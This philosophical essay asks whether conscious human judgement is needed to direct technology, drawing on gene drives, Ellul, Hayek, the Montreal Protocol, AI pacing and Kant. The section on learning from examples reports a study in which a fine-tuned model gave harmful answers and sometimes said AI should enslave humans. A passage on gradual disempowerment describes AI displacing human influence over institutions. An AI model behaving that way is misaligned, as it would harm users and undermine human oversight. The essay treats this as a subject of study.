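# Whether Conscious Human Judgement Is Necessary to Guide the Direction of Advanced Technology

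## What does it mean to say that conscious human judgement must guide technology?

The claim that conscious human judgement must guide technology is a position in ethics and political thought about who or what may set the course of powerful inventions. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal teaching document on artificial intelligence, contains a current version of the claim. In paragraph 97, Leo asks for "human intelligence, with its conscience and freedom" to guide technical innovation.

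The claim that conscious human judgement must guide technology combines several requirements. The guide must be human. It must have a conscience, meaning a sense of right and wrong, which people easily confuse with consciousness, meaning having experiences (Italian uses *coscienza* for both). It must also be free, presumably in the sense that it can weigh the options and choose a different one. Usually the claim also includes the idea that a choice that binds everybody ought to come from people. Someone can accept some of these requirements and reject others, and an argument for one may be irrelevant to the rest.

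The claim concerns the *direction of technology*, meaning which technologies go ahead, how fast, for what uses, and when they stop. The operation of a finished device is a separate matter. Whether airliners should have autopilots is a question of direction, but an autopilot can hold an aircraft level without anyone deciding how to respond to each gust of wind.

### The release of a gene drive

One example is the decision whether to release a gene drive that would eliminate a mosquito species that carries malaria. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in Gulf Times' *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024*. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene variant passes it to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive biases inheritance so that most of the offspring carry it. *A target product profile for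 a rapid diagnostic test* defines a gene drive as becoming prevalent in the whole population over successive generations.

A gene drive that sterilises female mosquitoes by disrupting a gene called *doublesex* spread to every mosquito in cage experiments and collapsed the population within 7 to 11 generations. The 2025 review *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* reports the same result from large cages. Developers are now planning field tests. The open questions are whether a drive released in the wild would harm other species, whether anyone could undo it, and who has the right to authorise it.

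### Judgement, deliberation and two kinds of consciousness

*Judgement* means deciding what is true, or what should be done, when no rule settles the question. A technician who checks that the mesh of a cage is fine enough is applying a rule, but deciding whether saving hundreds of thousands of lives a year justifies making a species extinct requires judgement. *Gene drives in our future*, a 2018 paper on the technology and its governance, treats the ethical implications of engineering an extinction as greater than those of shrinking a population, but no formula converts that difference into a number of lives.

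*Deliberation* means weighing reasons for and against before deciding. A person can judge without deliberating. For example, an entomologist with thirty years' experience may see that a proposed trial site is unsuitable and only afterwards work out why.

"Conscious" is the hardest word in the claim to define. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because the word refers to several different things, and he distinguishes two of them. One of these, *phenomenal consciousness*, is felt experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase Block takes from Thomas Nagel (1974). Block concedes that phenomenal consciousness cannot be defined without circularity and that one can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing and being in pain.

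On Block's account, a mental state has *access consciousness* when its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, with or without any feeling. Block treats speech as the least important of the three, since he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states. The notion is functional, in that a state is access-conscious because of what it does in the system it belongs to.

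Block gives examples of experience and access occurring separately. A woman deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside her window for some time. Block argues that she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Block knew of no actual person with access but no experience, and so invented the "superblindsighter", who has no visual experience of one part of the visual field but finds that correct information about it pops into mind, much as the answer to a puzzle might.

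The distinction matters because of a fallacy that Block found in the research on blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when told to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. They cannot reason from the information or act on it unprompted. Several writers concluded that consciousness must make information available for reasoning and action, since these patients lack both the consciousness and the availability. Block replies that because the patients lack access to the stimulus as well as experience of it, the missing access is enough to explain the failure. Experience may still make access possible in human beings, but the blindsight argument does not establish that it does.

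A member of a biosafety committee might be told that she must be "conscious of the risks." If this means that information about the risks must be available to her when she reasons and votes, it is plainly right, and almost trivial. But it does not support the *consciousness requirement*, the claim that only a phenomenally conscious being can make the judgements that properly guide technology. That claim is much stronger and needs its own arguments.

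Philosophers often isolate consciousness by imagining a *philosophical zombie*, a duplicate of a person that behaves identically but feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) sets out the strict version, in which the duplicate matches a human being in every physical respect. In 1931, the psychologist G. F. Stout described a whole world of zombies, where human bodies would still build bridges and telephones and speak in Parliament without experiencing anything. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible, and meant it as an objection to the theory that experience has no effects.

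Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are conceivable. David Chalmers sees no contradiction in the description. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who find it coherent have not imagined it thoroughly enough. In his view, consciousness is a large complex of informational capacities, which a perfect duplicate would also have. His position is close to functionalism, which rules out zombies because it holds that mental states consist in causal relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour.

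If functionalism is true, anything that performed all the internal and external functions of a human judge would also have experience, so the consciousness requirement could never exclude a candidate that had passed every other test. If functionalism is false, consciousness is a separate requirement. Hardly anyone thinks strict zombies exist, but Block also describes a weaker case, a robot that computes exactly what a person computes on silicon that does not support experience. Many philosophers who reject strict zombies accept that a merely functional duplicate might feel nothing, so the weaker case matters more for machines.

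### Three things "necessary" can mean

Someone who calls conscious human judgement necessary for the mosquito decision may mean that the decision would be *worse* without it. This is a claim about results, and the difference could be small or large. Testing the claim requires comparing the decisions of people who consciously weigh the evidence with those made by another method, such as a statistical model or a fixed rule.

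The comparison would be hard to carry out. The 2026 paper *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* says that scientifically based strategies for evaluating environmental safety are lacking, so it might be difficult to tell a good decision from a lucky one even years later. Informed people also disagree about what is delaying the decision. Maya Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease exists and that people need only be brave enough to use it, whereas Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* emphasizes the evidence that countries still need. Still, evidence could in principle settle the matter, and if a procedure without conscious experience turned out to choose better, anyone who had meant only that conscious judgement chooses better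 would have to let the procedure choose.

A different claim is that nothing without experience can *judge at all*, whatever its track record. On this view, even a system that gave the best answer every time would only be producing outputs that people could use in their own judgements. For the gene drive, the demand is that some being with experience reach the verdict. If a ministry adopted a model's recommendation and nobody there made up their mind about it, then nobody judged that the mosquitoes should be released, however well things went afterwards. To conclude that conscious judgement must guide technology, we also need the premise that a decision of this kind has to come from judgement, and not from something else that does the same job.

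The word can also mean that a decision made without conscious human judgement would be *illegitimate*. A decision is legitimate when those subject to it have reason to accept it as binding, even if they disagree with it. In this sense, the right people must decide in the right way, and nobody has settled who the right people are.

Gregory Lanzaro and Ana Kormos, who develop gene drive mosquitoes, argue in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (2025) that the host country's authorities should regulate small confined trials, whose risks they consider very different from those of full deployment. But mosquitoes cross borders, and the 2026 review *Reinventing malaria control* describes informed consent from everyone in a trial region as effectively impossible to get and finds no globally binding framework to replace it. Governments have moved some way towards common standards. Target Malaria,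 a research consortium that works on gene drive mosquitoes, reported that governments at a 2024 UN conference in Cali welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. In October 2026 they adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

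That dispute is about whose consent counts and which government may give approval, not about felt experience. The consciousness requirement depends on a further claim, that a verdict can bind people only if a being that feels has reached it.

Evidence for one of these claims can have no bearing on the others. Suppose that panels of experts forecast the spread of a gene drive more accurately than the best software. That would support the claim about results. It would not show that the software fails to judge, since it might simply judge less well, and it would not give a panel in California authority over a village in West Africa. Or suppose that a philosopher proved that judging requires experience. The best decisions about mosquitoes might still come from something that does not judge, just as a thermostat, which judges nothing, keeps a room at a steadier temperature than a person with a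 valve does. Legitimacy is independent of both the quality of results and the ability to judge. Voters accept elections that they think went the wrong way, and a committee of wise and feeling people may have no standing to decide for anyone else.

### Conscious, deliberate, human

The adjectives in the claim come apart as well. Each row below imagines someone or something that approves the release of the gene drive.

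| Who approves the release | Felt experience? | Weighs reasons? | Human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official who signs by habit | Yes | No | Yes |
| A zombie expert | No | Yes, as far as anyone can observe | In body |
| An intelligent, feeling non-human | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company board | Its members have it; the board probably does not | Yes | Its members are |

Suppose an official signs her fortieth permit of the month without opening the file. She is human and awake, and may feel bored. If her signature satisfied the claim that conscious human judgement must guide technology, the claim would require very little, and its defenders would surely say that she had not exercised judgement. She has experience but lacks access, because the contents of the file never became available to her as premises, and without access she could not deliberate about them.

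The zombie expert duplicates the best malaria ecologist alive. It reads the trial data, answers objections and changes its recommendation when the data change, but it feels nothing. By construction it decides exactly as the ecologist would, so a person who cares only about results has no reason to prefer her. Anyone who still objects to relying on the zombie must argue that it does not really judge, or that nobody has reason to accept a verdict from a being to which nothing matters. Experience may help human beings decide, but that would not show that every good decision-maker needs it. Block makes the comparison with a computer that runs on water, which fails without the water even though an electrical computer can carry out the same computation dry.

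Suppose next that the decision belongs to a visitor from another planet, who suffers and hopes as people do and weighs the reasons more carefully than most. A rule that only humans may decide would exclude her even though she is conscious, so excluding her needs some other justification. A natural one is that she will not live with malaria or the altered ecosystem. That is a serious reason, but it applies equally to a human minister on another continent. It therefore supports a narrower rule, that the people affected should decide.

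When a company board makes a decision, it is hard to say who judged. If nine directors debate and vote five to four, each of them is conscious and human, but the decision belongs to the board, and the five in the majority may have had incompatible reasons for their votes. If the board's decision counts as guidance, something that probably has no experience of its own can guide technology, as long as it has people in it. If only the directors' separate judgements count, most large technological decisions have no single judge behind them.

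### Judging every decision, or authorising a process

The claim does not specify how often people must exercise judgement. They might judge each decision as it comes up, or authorise a process once and keep the power to revoke it. For example, a parliament could set out how a gene drive moves from cages to an island and then to the mainland, what evidence each step needs, and who monitors the result, then leave the steps themselves to an agency or software. Gene-drive researchers already work with roughly similar testing pathways, in which exposure rises in stages.

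Someone who cares about results can accept the arrangement as long as the results are good. Someone who cares about legitimacy can often accept it too, since legislatures give agencies the power to make binding decisions and can take it back. The arrangement is harder to reconcile with the view that only beings with conscious experience judge. Parliament judged the process sound, but if software took the last step, it is possible that nobody judged that these mosquitoes should be released on this day.

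All of this depends on revocation being possible, which can be difficult in mosquito control. An older method releases sterile males, whose effect lasts a single generation, so a government that changes its mind only has to stop releasing them. Gene drives vary in how easily they spread. Threshold-dependent drives spread only where carriers already make up a large enough share of the population, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt has proposed a localised drive of this type as the safer choice. In their *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (2025), Lanzaro and Kormos answer that such a drive is not cheap or scalable enough to eliminate malaria from sub-Saharan Africa. They favour low-threshold drives, which can spread from a small number of carriers, with first trials on remote oceanic islands whose mosquitoes do not interbreed with others.

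A low-threshold gene drive could clear a continent of malaria because it spreads on its own, but this would also make it hard to call back. If a parliament withdrew its permission the day after a mainland release, the drive would keep spreading. The power to revoke permission protects people only until such a release, so any judgement the decision needs has to come before it.

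## Has anyone's deliberate judgement ever directed technology?

It is unclear whether parliaments, or anyone else, can direct a technology by judging it in advance. Several twentieth-century writers thought that people's decisions have little effect on how technology develops, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of economic life goes better without anyone directing it. If they were right, something other than conscious human judgement has mostly determined the direction of technology.

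### Ellul on efficiency

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sceptical answer in *The Technological Society* (1954). His subject is *technique*, by which he meant every method that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, including bookkeeping and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul thought the search for efficiency leaves people little to decide. If an engineer finds that one process yields four tonnes and another yields three, the measurement settles which to use, and a factory owner who prefers the less productive process will lose business to one who does not.

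The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, reconstructs Ellul's reasons for expecting technique to keep growing by itself. People everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, every technical field has an organised body of people looking for them, and existing techniques supply the parts for new combinations. Under these conditions, each invention has a time when someone is almost bound to make it. The evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber listed the telegraph, the telephone and photography among his examples, and concluded that it made no difference to society whether Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray invented the telephone in 1876.

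Some scientists have acknowledged that if one person does not do a piece of research, someone else may. Werner Heisenberg was a prisoner of the Allies in 1945 when he heard about Hiroshima. He told his fellow physicists that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that if he and his colleagues suppressed the new science, they would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers.

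Ellul did not deny that governments choose which research to fund. As Winner explains, Ellul held that such choices are insignificant for the whole body of techniques, so a cancelled project does not refute him. A better reply is that independent invention is evidence about when inventions appear, but little evidence about what people do with them. Someone would probably have discovered fission even if Hahn had not. But the bomb of 1945 required a government willing to spend about two billion dollars, and Germany, where Hahn made his discovery, never built one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes a similar point from the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through.

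Ellul's own history of technique also counts against him. He says that special interests drove its rise. The French revolutionary state wanted power over its enemies, and the bourgeoisie wanted profit. As late as 1848, workers were demanding the suppression of machinery. On this account, identifiable people wanted industrial technology and defeated others who did not. Ellul answers that comfort and Marx's promise that machines would free them later won over the masses. But if technique advances because nearly everyone wants it to, it could stop when they no longer do. Matlack (2014) reports in *Confronting the Technological Society* that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's argument but complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster."

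### Drift, and the problem of timing

Winner thinks Ellul got several facts wrong, including how discoveries happen, but takes his general worry seriously. His best example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them round up the herds in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The reindeer went wild and had fewer calves, perhaps because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile, so they sold their stock and left herding, and an egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

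The Skolts chose to adopt the snowmobile but not its effects on them. Winner distinguishes choosing a technology from adapting to the conditions it brings, and thinks that most people's dealings with technology are adaptation. He calls the overall pattern *technological drift*, in which many innovations, each adopted for narrow reasons, combine in ways that nobody anticipated. People also adjust their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner calls "reverse adaptation" in a passage that Mars Hill Audio discusses.

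Drift is a problem for democracies because people usually organise to defend interests they know about. If they learn of a harm only after it has taken hold, they can ask for little more than compensation. Winner compares this to closing the barn door after the horses have left.

One reply is that Winner asks too much. He himself notes that Solon of Athens warned long ago that nobody can tell how an action will end. If directing something meant foreseeing all its effects, nobody would ever have directed a war or a school either. To direct a technology, it may be enough to notice when things go wrong and be able to change them.

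David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why even this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Writers now call this *Collingridge's dilemma*. He advised preferring technologies that people can monitor and reverse at low cost, so that they can correct mistakes. By that standard, a low-threshold gene drive is about the worst case, and releasing sterile males is one of the best.

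Leaded petrol fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma better than the first. Thomas Midgley found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and carmakers went on to build engines that needed it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Several doctors had warned in the 1920s that lead from exhausts would poison the public, but the companies and officials who could have acted did not accept the evidence. Better forecasts would help with the dilemma only if those in charge were prepared to believe them.

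### Hayek on doing without a director

Ellul and Winner regret that nobody is in charge, but Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no one person or committee could coordinate an economy. The relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows particular facts about a time and place, such as that a certain ship is sailing half empty. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before it reached a planner, and nobody could write some of it down.

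In his example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, so the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly any of them know why the price of tin rose, and they do not need to. Nobody directs these changes, but the result is roughly what a planner with complete information would have ordered.

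The same reasoning applies to the choice of technologies. No ministry knows which battery will turn out best, so it seems wise to let many firms try and let the failures close. Everyone involved may be conscious and think hard about their own part, but nobody judges the outcome. The mechanism doesn't require traders to have experiences either, since a purchasing program that bought less tin when the price rose would do just as well. If good results are all that matters, Hayek gives a reason to doubt that conscious direction of the whole is even desirable.

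The strongest reply is that prices leave out harm to people who are not part of the sale. A buyer of leaded petrol paid nothing for the damage to other people's children. Hayek accepted this, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he gave factory smoke and deforestation as cases where competition fails and some other form of control is needed. Markets also respond to what people can pay, and many of those most at risk from malaria have little money. A gene drive would be hard to sell even to the rich, since it would protect everyone in the area whether or not they had paid. For these reasons, the decision about the mosquitoes cannot be left to the market.

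Many successful technologies have been shaped by both deliberate judgement and competition. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the 1970s through competition among manufacturers, but governments created much of the demand. In 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a fixed price for twenty years. Legislators judged that the country should have more solar power and left firms to work out how to produce it cheaply.

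### Three attempts to steer

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with containment measures that were stricter for experiments that looked riskier. For some experiments, these measures included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

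Winner wrote in 1977 that there was little evidence of anyone suppressing their own work for fear of its consequences. Berg's moratorium is a partial exception, since it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The Asilomar conference settled how to do the research but hardly considered whether to do it. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and most participants had careers in the field. In 1976, by contrast, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for some months while a board of local residents heard the evidence. The board then allowed the work under conditions.

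The 1987 Montreal Protocol achieved much more. Around 1930 Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe substitute for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then air conditioners, spray cans and foams also relied on CFCs. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and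 by about 2066 over Antarctica.

People deliberately stopped using CFCs, a profitable and well-entrenched technology, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's theory. He could answer that refrigeration itself kept growing. The governments also had some luck, because only a few companies made most of the CFCs and they could develop substitutes. But governments also designed the treaty to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, have rich members pay into a fund for poorer ones, and let members tighten the limits as evidence came in. They needed that flexibility because some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which members agreed in 2016 to cut as well.

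Artificial intelligence is a current case. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

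On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the dates as November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable."

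In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because the company's other research continues during the six weeks.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects more from this measure, estimating that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates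 are well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for.

These estimates deserve some caution because the AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, until 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Gould and Bostock used its model, so their result is not an independent check. Days of progress also don't measure whether the delay achieved its stated purpose. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the decision may have been worth making even if it barely changes when dangerous systems arrive. But the decision seems to have had very little effect on the pace of the technology, since Anthropic deliberately changed only its own plans and its competitors could carry on.

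### Who judges when a panel votes?

Companies and treaty conferences made most of these decisions, and it is not clear that such bodies judge as a person does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that it acts on. They do not suppose that the group has a mind separate from its members' minds. Part of their argument comes from a puzzle about voting.

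Suppose three people must decide whether to release a gene drive, and all agree that they should do so only if it is both safe and beneficial.

| | Is it safe? | Is it beneficial? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three think the drive is safe, two think it is beneficial, and two oppose the release. If the panel votes directly on the release, it rejects it. If it votes on safety and benefit and follows the results to their conclusion, it releases the mosquitoes even though most of its members oppose doing so.

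List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, weigh all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are connected as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. To be consistent, a panel must sometimes give an answer that most of its members reject, so its judgements are more than a tally of its members' judgements.

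The example becomes more troubling if the release also requires the consent of neighbouring countries, and each member thinks that a different one of the three conditions fails. Every condition then passes by two votes to one. A panel that votes on the conditions will therefore approve the release, although all three members are conscious people who judge that the mosquitoes should not be released.

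So having conscious members is not enough to make a group's decision consciously guided, at least if that means somebody consciously reached the verdict. A defender of conscious guidance could say that the members knowingly accepted the procedure, much as a judge may apply a law she would have voted against. This is more convincing if they review the result before acting on it. List and Pettit describe a panel that takes a provisional vote, checks whether the answers are consistent, and then discusses which one to change. The members then consider the decision as a whole, which they may never do if they only fill in ballots.

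In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), List tentatively argues that groups have no phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, the panel itself is not a conscious judge, and anyone who thinks that only a feeling being can judge must say that the parties to the Montreal Protocol made no judgement as a group.

### Institutions that needed people

Large institutions may have no experience of their own and may not simply add up their members' judgements. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that they have served people as well as they have partly because they needed people. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers and customers. People who could strike, emigrate or refuse to fight had some influence over how these institutions behaved, even if nobody at the top was wise or kind. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens'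 work, and often answer to them less.

The authors fear that AI will remove this influence by doing the work instead. A state that gets its revenue and defence from machines has less reason to care what its citizens want, and it may also use AI to shape what they believe. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. The authors think the problem would remain even if each AI system did what its designers intended, because the systems would mostly work for institutions that no longer needed people. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

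Much of the control that people have had over technology may never have come from anyone's deliberate judgement about it. Weavers who went on strike over new looms may have had no view on the future of industry, but their employer still had to deal with the strike.

Critics object that people would keep their formal powers. Shareholders could still dismiss a board, and voters could still remove a government. With AI advisers that served their interests, they could find out where a policy was leading and oppose it out of self-interest. These critics think the more likely danger is that a few people use AI to take power from the rest. Supporters of the argument reply with an imagined contest between two groups, each with its own AI. Both ask their AI for as much power as possible, but the second group adds the condition that its human members stay in charge. If that condition puts the second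 group at any disadvantage, the first group wins. Much of the disagreement is about how large the disadvantage would be and whether laws or treaties could keep the first group from competing without the condition.

Jedlička objects that the scenario is technologically deterministic, because nearly all its feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, perhaps long before the most powerful systems arrive, and the appeal from 1,386 employees is some evidence that they do. But resistance has often worked through strikes and refusals to serve, which put pressure only on institutions that still need people. The opposition Jedlička predicts would have to form while institutions still have that need, and according to Winner such opposition tends to come late.

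## Why do some thinkers hold that calculation cannot replace judgement?

Institutions that stopped needing people's labour might still need their judgement, if machines could not supply it. Several philosophers and at least one prominent computer scientist have argued that machines cannot supply it because they only calculate. Calculating means reaching an answer by carrying out fixed steps on numbers or symbols. Most of these arguments do not depend on felt experience.

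### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant gave an early argument of this kind in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He uses "judgement" to mean the ability to tell whether a rule covers a case.

Suppose that a ministry may release a gene drive only if it will do "no serious harm" to other species, and a trial finds that a bat which eats the mosquitoes has declined by 6%. Someone has to say whether that is serious. The ministry could add a rule that only a decline above 10% is serious, but then someone has to say which bats to count, over how many years, and whether to allow for a drought. Kant's argument generalises the difficulty:

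1. To use a rule, one must tell which cases it covers.
2. If that always took a further rule, one would have to tell which cases the further rule covers, and so on without end.
3. So anyone who applies rules must at some point apply one without the help of another.

Kant concludes that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them in a particular case. In a footnote he says that a lack of judgement is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that it has no remedy.

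The argument seems right, but consciousness isn't part of it, and it doesn't obviously exclude machines. A computer doesn't need to look up a rule for applying its instructions, because its circuits simply respond to them, and the regress stops there. Whether a machine would respond *well* to a case nobody foresaw is still an open question.

Kant's wider theory does involve consciousness, since he holds that all of a person's experience must belong to a single self-consciousness. But he also thinks people cannot observe how they match concepts to things. The concept "dog", for example, gives the imagination a rule for sketching a four-footed animal in general. Kant calls this "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul." If he is right, the regress ends in something people do without being conscious of how they do it.

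### Can anyone write morality down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) gave a related argument about autonomous weapons, in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons". The philosopher John Danaher sets it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
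2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise it.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the rules, a case will turn up where applying them mechanically seems wrong. In Plato's example, the rule that one should return what one has borrowed fails when the lender of a weapon has since gone mad. Dancy goes further and argues that general principles are no part of moral judgement.

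Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires, which might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on cases until they fit together. Their argument requires only that a programmed robot could not have this capacity, whatever it is. Consciousness is therefore only one possible explanation of why no list of principles can fully capture morality, and the argument does not depend on it.

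Danaher disputes the first premise. A programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, without stating any. Engineers might one day also copy a human brain in silicon, again without having to write the principles down.

The argument seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. A machine that has learned from examples consists of a very long list of numbers, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, so in one sense it is entirely code. But nobody could read that list as a set of moral principles, which is the kind of code McDowell thought impossible. If codifying morality means stating its principles, a machine does not need it, and the first premise is false. If any program counts as a code, McDowell and Dancy give little reason to believe the second premise. The argument is a good one against robots that follow written rules, but it does not apply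 to robots that learn.

Purves and colleagues also argue, without relying on codes, that people who fight should act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot, because it cannot take anything as a reason. Danaher illustrates the problem with a soldier of sound moral judgement who is slow and easily confused, and so picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no grasp of moral reasons that picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues still object to such a machine, but they concede that much better results could outweigh their objection. That concession seems necessary, since a civilian in the area would have little reason to prefer the soldier. In a follow-up paper, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, a worry that does concern felt experience.

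### Learning from examples

Kant called examples the "go-cart" of judgement, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. He thought that people without a natural talent for judgement would always need them.

Modern AI systems learn mostly from examples. A neural network typically starts with random numbers and produces an answer. A training program measures how far that answer is from the one in the example, changes every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody has to define "serious harm". The network learns to respond to new cases through something like practice, which is roughly how Kant thought people escape the regress.

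But examples need interpreting too. Kant noticed that they seldom fit their rule exactly, and any set of examples fits more than one rule. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws and the user got no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples explained that they wanted the insecure code for a class on security. The model had apparently drawn a broader rule from the original examples, about what kind of assistant to be.

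Some developers nevertheless agree with McDowell about the limits of rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly describes values and the reasons for them, and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few cases, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic is trying to train judgement partly because it thinks rules cannot anticipate every situation, an observation that Purves and colleagues used to argue against machine judgement.

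### Decisions that computers ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that what people ought to let computers do mattered more than what computers could do. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

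Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguishes deciding, which people can program, from choosing, which takes judgement. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the book is about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. In the central passage, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He objects that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make a computer wise. This argument would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer.

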